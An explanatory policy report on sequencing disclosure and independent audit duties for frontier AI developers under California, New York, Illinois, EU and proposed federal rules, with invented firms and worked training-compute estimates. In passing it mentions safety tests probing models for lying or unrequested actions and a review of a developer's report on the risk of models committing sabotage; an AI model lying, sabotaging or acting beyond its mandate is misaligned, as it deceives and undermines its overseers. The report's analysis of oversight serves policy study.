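# Phasing in mandatory disclosure and independent checks of AI developers' compute and safety-testing figures

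## What is disclosed, who checks it, and why the order matters

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these companies to publish information about their models and about how they guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Only the Illinois law also requires the largest developers to hire an independent party to check their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Few people are qualified to do these checks, and there is no agreed way to measure much of what developers disclose. Lawmakers therefore have to decide in what order to impose the duties, and on whom.

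### Disclosure and assurance

Disclosure is information that a developer must publish, or file with a regulator, about its models or conduct. Assurance is an independent party's conclusion on whether that information meets stated criteria. The developer makes a statement, the auditor examines it, and the reader decides whether to rely on it. The reader may be a regulator, an insurer, a hospital choosing software or a member of the public.

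The main document in these laws is the safety framework. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a large developer in California must write, follow and publish a framework describing how it approaches specified high-risk situations. Most of the other requirements concern public reporting of a system's capabilities, purpose, risks and safety incidents, as the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explains. The law firm Cooley describes similar requirements in Illinois, where a developer must publish a new frontier model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use before releasing it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say what part outside evaluators played. In addition, they must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the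 risks from models they use inside the company, by default every three months.

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can check its risk assessments the way they can check a release date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give several reasons why publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust. Developers have legitimate grounds to keep many details confidential, interpreting the rest takes expertise, and outsiders have learned from other industries to be wary of companies that assess their own work. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

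From January 2027, Illinois prohibits material misstatements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Such penalties give developers a reason to be careful, but finding a false statement still takes someone with access to the records and the skill to read them.

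Not every outsider who works on a model provides assurance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside work that tests a developer's safety conclusions from work that only adds expertise or staff during a busy period of testing. A biologist who designs a test for a developer, for example, may do valuable work without reaching a conclusion about any of the developer's public claims. The distinction matters because most of what is now called independent checking happens on the developer's terms. Safety claims still rest on evaluations that developers produced themselves or bought from assessors they selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

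### What an auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. This definition implies four conditions: a definite claim or record to examine, written criteria to judge it against, evidence, and an auditor competent to weigh that evidence. Independence is a further requirement, and it is hard to meet because evaluators generally sign contracts with the companies whose systems they examine. But even a fully independent auditor cannot carry out an audit without written criteria.

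Suppose a developer reports annual revenue of $600 million, which would put it above the $500 million line for the heaviest duties in Illinois. The subject of the audit is one number for one company over one period. Accounting rules supply the criteria. For example, if a customer pays in advance for two years of service, the rules determine how much of the payment counts as this year's revenue. For evidence, the auditor can read the contracts, trace payments to bank statements and ask customers to confirm what they paid. Accountants train and sit examinations to do this work.

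Now suppose the same developer reports that its new model correctly answered 40 of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and concludes that the model would give a novice no meaningful help in making a weapon. An auditor with access to the logs can confirm the 40. The conclusion is what the reader cares about, and there the conditions start to fail:

- **Criteria.** No agreed rule settles which questions belong in the test, how hard the testers must work to draw out the model's full ability (the field calls this elicitation), or what score would count as dangerous. There is little agreement even about what the key risks are and how they might arise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).
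- **Evidence.** The logs cover the test and nothing else. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results tell us much outside the specific settings of the test. The model may also have met the questions during training, in which case the score partly reflects memory.
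- **Competence.** When testers attack a model to see what they can get out of it, the result depends on how skilled they are, as Brundage and colleagues note. A low score may mean a safe model or a weak tester.

Financial auditors also exercise judgement all the time, and they have failed badly, at Enron and Wirecard among others. But they work under written rules, so a second accountant can look at the same file and say where the first went wrong. Someone reviewing the virus test would often have no such rules to use.

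### Compute figures and safety tests

Two kinds of disclosure recur in what follows, and they sit at different distances from the accounting example.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Illinois counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 100,000 such chips running together would need about twelve days. Legislators like the measure because it is a count and because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues use a training-compute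 figure as their example of a claim an auditor could verify as simply true or false. Someone still has to write rules on which operations to include. The figure also gives little direct information about danger, so Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by what models can do.

Developers may have to report more than the compute they use for training. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel of experts advising California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. They could presumably report this in a familiar unit, but it is unclear what would count, such as whether to include the computing used when an engineer has a model fix a bug in the training code.

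In a safety test, researchers usually put a set of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse its responses. They may be measuring what the system can do or looking for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. A developer may claim that it ran a test, that the test gave a certain result, or that the result implies something about risk. Each of these claims is harder to check than the one before, since the first can be checked against records and the last is a prediction. Testing is also getting harder as products grow more complicated. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that widening a test from a single model to a whole system, and then to several systems acting together, introduces many more sources of variation in the result.

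### From voluntary reporting to the first audit mandate

Reporting was voluntary at first. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. President Biden then ordered developers to inform the federal government about the training of any model above 10^26 operations and about the results of their safety tests (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and states then passed their own laws. In June 2025 a group of researchers convened by California's governor published its recommendations. The governor signed a disclosure law, SB 53, that September, and it took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education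 (RAISE) Act. Neither state requires developers to undergo independent audits. The Illinois House then passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to none, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

### The sequencing problem

Industry contested the audit clause more than any other part of the Illinois bill. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions about AI safety without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms were already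 developing and that the large international accounting firms could also do the audits. Lawmakers kept the clause, clarified the auditors' qualifications and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

Both sides had a point, and together they had described a sequencing problem. People build audit methods and train auditors when they expect someone to pay for audits. Few developers will pay unless they have to, so without a duty the methods stay underdeveloped. But if the duty arrives before the methods do, auditors will have to sign statements that may mean little.

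There is reasonable evidence that independent auditing of AI developers is in short supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance already under way but fragmented and largely ad hoc. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and those with more worked under confidential, one-off contracts. However, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits at the lowest of their proposed levels. No law required the review, so voluntary demand can produce some auditing methods, but only where developers are willing.

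Mandatory audits, or the prospect of them, also seem to be encouraging the creation of institutions to support them. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for independent verification organizations (outside assessors whom the state would designate) and another creating a registry of evaluators, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for their own field, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These steps came well before the first Illinois audit is due, which fits Didech's argument, but the support is weak because cyberattacks by AI agents had alarmed lawmakers that summer, and they might have acted without the Illinois deadline. A registry of evaluators also doesn't supply the measurement methods they need. The think tank interface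 proposes that the EU's AI Office and member states fund the creation of an assessment market through grants and competitions, rather than relying on demand alone to produce assessors.

The cases that critics cite for the opposite danger, the empty report, are less direct evidence than they first appear. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points to the credit-rating agencies, which held government certification but still gave top ratings to bad packages of loans before the 2008 crash, because banks would otherwise have gone to a more compliant competitor. On these accounts, the first scheme failed because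 of its narrow scope and the second because of how the raters earned their money, so introducing the requirements later would not have fixed either. The cases do show that an audit with official standing can leave readers worse off than no audit, because readers relax when they see it.

### What lawmakers can stage

A phase-in addresses the sequencing problem by starting duties at different dates. Lawmakers can set separate schedules for which firms must comply, what they must disclose, and how strong a conclusion the auditor must reach.

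Phasing in the requirements by firm means starting with the largest developers, who can best afford to comply and whose models probably carry the most risk. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires audits only of developers above its compute and revenue thresholds, and a developer that crosses them later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

Illinois also phases in its requirements by type of disclosure. Basic filings on ownership and contacts start in January 2027, along with the ban on false statements. Frameworks, model reports and incident reports start in January 2028, on the same day as the audit duty. Developers will therefore not have a trial year of publishing in Illinois before audits begin, although the large ones will have had practice under California's law. Lawmakers could space the dates further apart, for example by requiring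 an audited compute figure some years before an audited statement about biological risk.

The auditor's conclusion can also become stronger over time, from a statement that the auditor found nothing wrong after limited checks to a statement that the information is correct. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of their own. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

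Some disclosures may have no workable method by any date a legislature could sensibly set. For these, lawmakers can grant relief, a rule that delays, softens or replaces a duty for a defined category of information. For instance, a developer might describe how it tested for a dangerous ability and what the test left out, without having to get an auditor's conclusion on what the result implies. The lack of a method is also a reason to give relief an end date, because a developer with permanent relief has no reason to pay anyone to work one out.

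## Which developers must report first

To phase in duties by firm, lawmakers need a way to sort developers by size. They have used or proposed four measures: the compute that went into a model, the company's revenue, its spending on AI research, and what the model can do. These measures often give different results, so a company can be in the top tier under one law and not be covered by another.

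### How lawmakers measure size

Almost every rule uses training compute as the first test of who must report. California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. The duties can therefore begin when training starts, before there is a finished model to test. The legal think tank LawAI recommends compute as a first filter, combined with tiers, exemptions and evaluations of what models can do, in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

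Most of the rules then use a financial threshold to separate large developers from small ones. California and Illinois set theirs at $500 million in gross revenue for the preceding calendar year. They include the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner. Accountants already audit revenue, so there should be few disputes about which developers are above the threshold. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, a rough guide to how many people use its products, and a poor guide to what its models can do.

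The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adds a spending test. It counts what a developer pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure and evaluate AI, regardless of how the developer accounts for the money. This covers a company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little. However, AI spending is harder to establish than revenue, because a company may use one data centre both to serve customers and to train models. The bill's definition covers amounts "attributable" to AI development but gives no rule for dividing shared costs.

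Capability is closest to what legislators worry about. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's proposal for federal law, suggests a capability threshold for later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Two measures have attempted such a test. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute line if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An early version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered a model trained with less than 10^26 operations if its developer expected it to match what models above that line could do in 2024, according to the forum post *Thoughts on SB 1047*.

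Under a capability threshold, a developer has to test its model, or predict the result, before it knows whether the law applies. Methods for testing capability are also much less settled than methods for counting operations. A developer that tests half-heartedly will get a low score and may escape the law. An outside body such as the Commission can make the judgement instead, but it needs access to the model and people who can test it.

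### What each tier owes

California has two tiers, and the lower one carries few duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the New York law as quite similar to California's, except that it requires more detailed safety frameworks and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also has two tiers and adds the annual audit to the upper one.

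The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its frontier rules have no revenue test. Kodama and Chen explain that the developer of such a model must meet the safety requirements unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that spells out how to comply. Meta declined and must show compliance another way.

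The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create three tiers of developers, each carrying the duties of the tiers below it. It would also bar states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of that clause, so the federal thresholds would in effect replace the states' thresholds. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to committee on 23 July 2026 and nothing after that. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but considers its scope and timing uncertain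 because government will be divided.

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill, which Politico first reported on 16 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft put the June framework's proposals into legislative form. The size test that commentators attach to the draft, $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, comes from that framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, after criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the clause that overrides state laws, so the wording may still change.

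| Rule and tier | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
| California SB 53: large frontier developer | Also has group revenue above $500 million | Also: publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
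| New York RAISE Act | Same lines as California | Similar to California, with more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315: frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection |
| Illinois SB 315: large frontier developer | Also has group revenue above $500 million | Also: registration; safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; quarterly reports on internal use; annual independent audit |
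| EU AI Act | Offers a model above 10^25 operations in the EU, whatever its revenue | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): frontier developer | Has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): large | Also, over 36 months, has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also: registration; safety framework; quarterly reports on internal use; annual independent audit |
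| FRONTIER Act (bill): very large | Also, over 36 months, has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also: continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |
| Anthropic's framework, the basis of its draft bill | Trains models above 10^25 operations and has either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Test for four kinds of risk; safety framework with annual certification; risk report every six months; review by an independent evaluator |

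Duties to report incidents can cover different events. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result, whereas any such theft would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act.

### Three invented firms

Three invented companies show how much the choice of test affects who must report first. Each operates in the three states and the EU, and the money figures are annual.

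- **Firm A** has revenue of $30 billion and has trained a model with 5×10^26 operations.
- **Firm B** has revenue of $90 million, spends $1.2 billion on AI research, and has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations.
- **Firm C** has revenue of $60 billion and has trained a model with 4×10^25 operations.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Large: all duties | Lower tier: basic duties | Nothing |
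| Illinois | Large: all duties, including the audit | Lower tier: basic duties, no audit | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Very large, if its AI spending reached $10 billion over 36 months | Large: includes the annual audit | Nothing |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered, if AI brings in more than $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion on AI research | Covered | Covered, if AI brings in more than $500 million or it spends more than $1 billion on AI research |

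The laws already passed clearly cover Firm A, but its status under the two federal proposals is less certain. A company with $30 billion in revenue from other businesses could in principle train one big model while spending less than $10 billion on AI over three years, which would keep it out of the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. If it also earned little from AI and spent less than $1 billion a year on AI research, Anthropic's framework would not cover it at all.

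Firm B has few duties in Illinois. Its report on a new model has to give only basic facts, such as the company's website and the languages the model supports. The firm does not have to publish a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments, or hire an auditor. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

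There is little to enforce these duties, though. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text applies only to large frontier developers. If Firm B reports an incident three weeks late, the attorney general cannot seek a fine under that clause. The clause that Kodama and Chen quote from California's law has the same limit.

Firm C has no duties under the laws of Illinois or the other two states because its model used only 40% of the compute that would bring it under them. Its revenue is twice Firm A's, but revenue makes no difference for a developer below the compute threshold. In Europe, the same model is at four times the European threshold, so Firm C has the full set of duties there. Illinois residents could presumably read the public documents that Firm C produces for European regulators and might learn a fair amount about the model from them, but they would not have an Illinois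 audit of it.

### Revenue, risk and the ability to pay

Supporters usually defend a size test as proportionate, because writing a framework, keeping records for an auditor and paying the auditor's fee take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a big one's. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made this case in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's announcement of the bill. He said that tying coverage to substantial AI research investment would spare startups and avoid "one-size-fits-all mandates". Another argument is that so few people can audit frontier developers that it makes sense to send them first to the companies whose models reach the most users.

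However, a model's risk does not depend on its developer's revenue. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has few paying customers. A young company may also have a smaller security team and less experience of handling incidents. If it releases its model's weights for anyone to download, the model can spread widely without bringing in any revenue. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing, told AP that overseeing models gets harder as they become more powerful. AVERI supports requiring audits of all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

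Firm B is a problem for the proportionality argument, which is about who can afford to comply, because a company that spends $1.2 billion a year on research can afford an audit. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost about 0.4% of that research budget. It would cost more than 5% of Firm B's revenue, but the firm is not paying its bills out of revenue. Many AI developers live on investors' money for years, so spending seems a better measure of both their means and their ambition.

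The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this view in its middle tier. The revenue threshold there is $50 million over three years, or less than $17 million a year, which will exclude hardly any company that also spends $1 billion on AI. But revenue matters again in the top tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on research over three years and earned $1 billion would stay in the middle tier, without continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, although its models might be as dangerous as any other developer's. The bill's sponsors could fix this by letting either the spending test or the revenue test suffice, as Anthropic's framework does.

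A drawback of the change is that spending is harder to verify than revenue, and a developer near the line would have reason to book some of its AI costs as general computing. Anthropic's revenue test has a similar weakness because it counts only revenue derived from AI. The $500 million line is less than 1% of Firm C's total revenue. If Firm C sells advertising next to search results that a model helps to rank, it is unclear how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI. A regulator would need to write a rule for allocating revenue to AI before it could determine whether Firm C was covered.

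Auditors in Illinois check compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and reports. Most of that section does not apply to Firm B, so changing only the audit clause to cover Firm B would leave auditors with just a website address and a list of languages to check. Lawmakers who want an audit of a company like Firm B would therefore also have to require it to publish a framework and its risk assessments. They could instead require published risk assessments without an audit, which would at least let outsiders compare Firm B's practices with Firm A's.

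### Cliffs and affiliates

The Illinois revenue line creates a steep cliff, a point at which a small change in size brings a large change in duties. A frontier developer with revenue of $499 million has the basic duties described above. One with $501 million must also register, publish and follow a framework, summarise its risk assessments, report every quarter on internal use, pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme and hire an auditor. It also faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

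The timing of the test can also leave a gap. Suppose Firm B's revenue rises from $90 million in 2028 to $2 billion in 2029. Illinois law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so Firm B becomes a large developer in January 2030 and then has 90 days before the audit duty applies. For all of 2029 it could sell a widely used model without publishing a framework under Illinois law. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would recalculate each developer's size on the first day of every month, over the preceding 36 months. A fast-growing company would meet the threshold within weeks of earning or spending enough. A company that shrank would stay covered longer, which seems right while its old models are still in use.

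Rules on affiliates stop a group from avoiding the higher tier by putting its model in a small subsidiary. If Firm C bought Firm B, their revenues would be combined and Firm B would become a large frontier developer in Illinois, even though its model and the people who built it had not changed. If Firm C instead bought a 30% stake without control and paid for most of Firm B's research, Firm B would probably remain in the lower tier. AI companies often raise money from much larger technology companies in this way, so the definition of control can matter as much as the revenue threshold.

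Illinois counts control exercised "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only companies that control, or are controlled by, another company through an intermediary. Read literally, it would leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. This is presumably a drafting error, and Congress could correct it in a few words.

Companies may also deliberately stay below a threshold. An AI developer would have little reason to hold its revenue under $500 million, since investors pay for growth. Compute looks easier to limit. A developer planning a run of 1.1×10^26 operations could cut it to 9×10^25, lose little in performance, and fall outside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Moving the remaining training into a separate round of fine-tuning would not work, because the state laws count later training of the same model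 towards the total. But the developer could instead improve its data or methods, which no compute threshold counts.

### Thresholds that age

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow as the technology improves. Developers buy more and better chips, so more models cross it. A forecast cited by JD Supra puts about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if trends continue. Many of those will be unremarkable by then. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less compute, which is why *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on operations may not last. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a newcomer could match Firm B's model a year later with about 7×10^25 operations, without coming under any of the three state laws. When Anthropic endorsed California's law,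 it accepted 10^26 as a starting point but said there was always a risk of missing some powerful models.

Someone therefore has to revise the threshold, and jurisdictions handle this differently. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will recommend updates to the law in an annual report from 2029. The legislature must still enact any changes in both states. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold itself, through delegated legislation, in response to more efficient algorithms or hardware.

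The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, with a review at least every two years. The official would have to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in efficiency into account. Yet those advances are the main reason a legislator might want a lower compute threshold. If dangerous models became cheap to train, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold. The drafters may have feared that an official with the power to lower thresholds would use it to cover small companies. A capability test for models below the compute threshold, like the one in the early version of SB 1047, would address some of that concern without lowering the threshold for everyone.

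Proposed financial thresholds have changed as well. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a revenue cut-off of around $100 million, with research or capital spending of around $1 billion as the alternative, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). Eleven months later it proposed a revenue cut-off of $500 million, counting only AI revenue and adjusting for inflation, and kept the research spending cut-off at $1 billion. Anthropic's own revenue is far above both revenue cut-offs, so the change affects only smaller developers. Firm B would have been covered under both proposals because of its spending.

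### What happened to later waves elsewhere

None of the three state laws sets a date on which smaller developers must take on the heavier duties. A company like Firm B joins the upper tier when it grows enough or when a legislature changes the threshold. Lawmakers might still treat large developers as the first phase and plan to extend the duties once auditors have gained experience. Two other reporting regimes took this approach, and in both, most of the later phases never took effect.

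After the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, began with those whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was at least $75 million. These companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

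Smaller companies were supposed to follow a few months later. The SEC postponed their audit several times, finally to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2010. In July 2010, Congress exempted them permanently in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 Congress also gave newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion up to five years without the audit, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with revenue under $100 million even if their float was above the previous limit.

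The cut-off changed how some companies behaved. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that companies with a reason to stay under $75 million invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and disclosed more bad news, which all hold down the market value of their shares. Their evidence concerns a cut-off that managers could stay under fairly easily, for example by buying back shares. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is probably the compute cut-off.

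It is harder to say whether the exemption was a mistake. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and below the line and concluded that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies with the audit. Exempt companies are smaller and often weaker, so the lack of an audit may explain only part of the difference. The case for exempting Firm B is also weaker than the case for exempting a small listed manufacturer. Investors bear most of the loss if the manufacturer's accounts are wrong, but a catastrophe involving Firm B's model would mostly harm people with no connection to the company.

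The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, was more ambitious. It was to make about 50,000 companies report on matters such as emissions and working conditions, and it set out the waves in advance:

- For the 2024 financial year, large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees.
- For 2025, other large companies, meaning those that met two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above €50 million, and assets above €25 million.
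- For 2026, small and medium-sized listed companies.

Most companies in the first wave published their reports in 2025. That April, before the two later waves had to report, the EU postponed their deadlines by two years. It then narrowed the directive's scope through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which became final in February 2026. The directive now applies only to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million. The Commission had originally proposed the same employee threshold but a much lower turnover threshold, and estimated that even this would exempt about 80% of the companies. Listed small and medium-sized companies are no longer covered, nor are some first-wave companies that had already built reporting systems and published a report.

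In both regimes, opponents used the delay to argue for an exemption, and a company that expects relief has little reason to prepare. AI could turn out differently because the incidents of summer 2026 have created pressure for stricter rules. But Sarbanes-Oxley also followed a scandal, and eight years later Congress made the small-company exemption permanent. If legislators think a company like Firm B is dangerous enough to need a published framework and an audit, it is safer to include it in the first wave through a spending test and to postpone coverage only for companies they could accept never covering.

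## How a training-compute figure is made and checked

A developer near a compute threshold has to estimate how many operations it took to train its model, and a regulator may want to check the estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, stresses that the available methods give only an approximation.

### Two ways to estimate the total

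The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. They fall short because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

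Suppose Firm D, an invented company with annual revenue of $2 billion, trains a model on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most 9.89×10^14 operations a second in a 16-bit number format. At that rate, the chips would perform 1.54×10^26 operations in total. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 6.2×10^25.

The architecture method starts from the model. Training data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a forward pass, in which it calculates a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. This gives the formula:

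training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the training-compute figure. If Firm D's model has 400 billion active parameters and is trained on 25 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6.0×10^25 operations.

Firm D's two estimates differ by less than 3%, which is unusually close. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train notable models. The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and the gap varied widely between models.

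Utilisation is the least certain input to the hardware method. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language models. Someone who knew every other input for Firm D's run could therefore say only that the total was between 3.1×10^25 and 9.2×10^25. The European Commission assumes 50% in both of its worked examples of this method.

Mixing up number formats can also cause mistakes. Chips typically work twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. If a developer trained in 8-bit and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but put the 16-bit peak into the formula, its figure would be half the true one.

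Another difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations while its chips perform 1.5×10^25. Engineers use two measures of utilisation, one that includes the repeated work and one that leaves it out, so an auditor has to find out which one a developer used.

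The architecture formula leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate the words in a long text to one another. This rarely changes the result much. Erben and colleagues report that, for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a gap of about 6%. The gap would grow if developers trained mainly on very long texts.

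A more serious problem is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. The formula counts the operations used to learn from tokens but not those used to generate them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) puts generation at about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the developer discards most attempts, generating them all can take more operations than learning from the rest. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 500 times as many operations as learning from it.

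### Which operations count

Besides its main training run, Firm D uses another 3.0×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. Before the main run, it also used an older model to generate synthetic data, meaning text that a model produces for use in training, which took 1.5×10^25 operations. If the older model also had 400 billion active parameters, it generated about 19 trillion tokens. Firm D might have kept only the best tenth of them.

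| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.2×10^25 | 6.2×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0×10^25 | 9.2×10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 1.5×10^25 | 1.07×10^26 |

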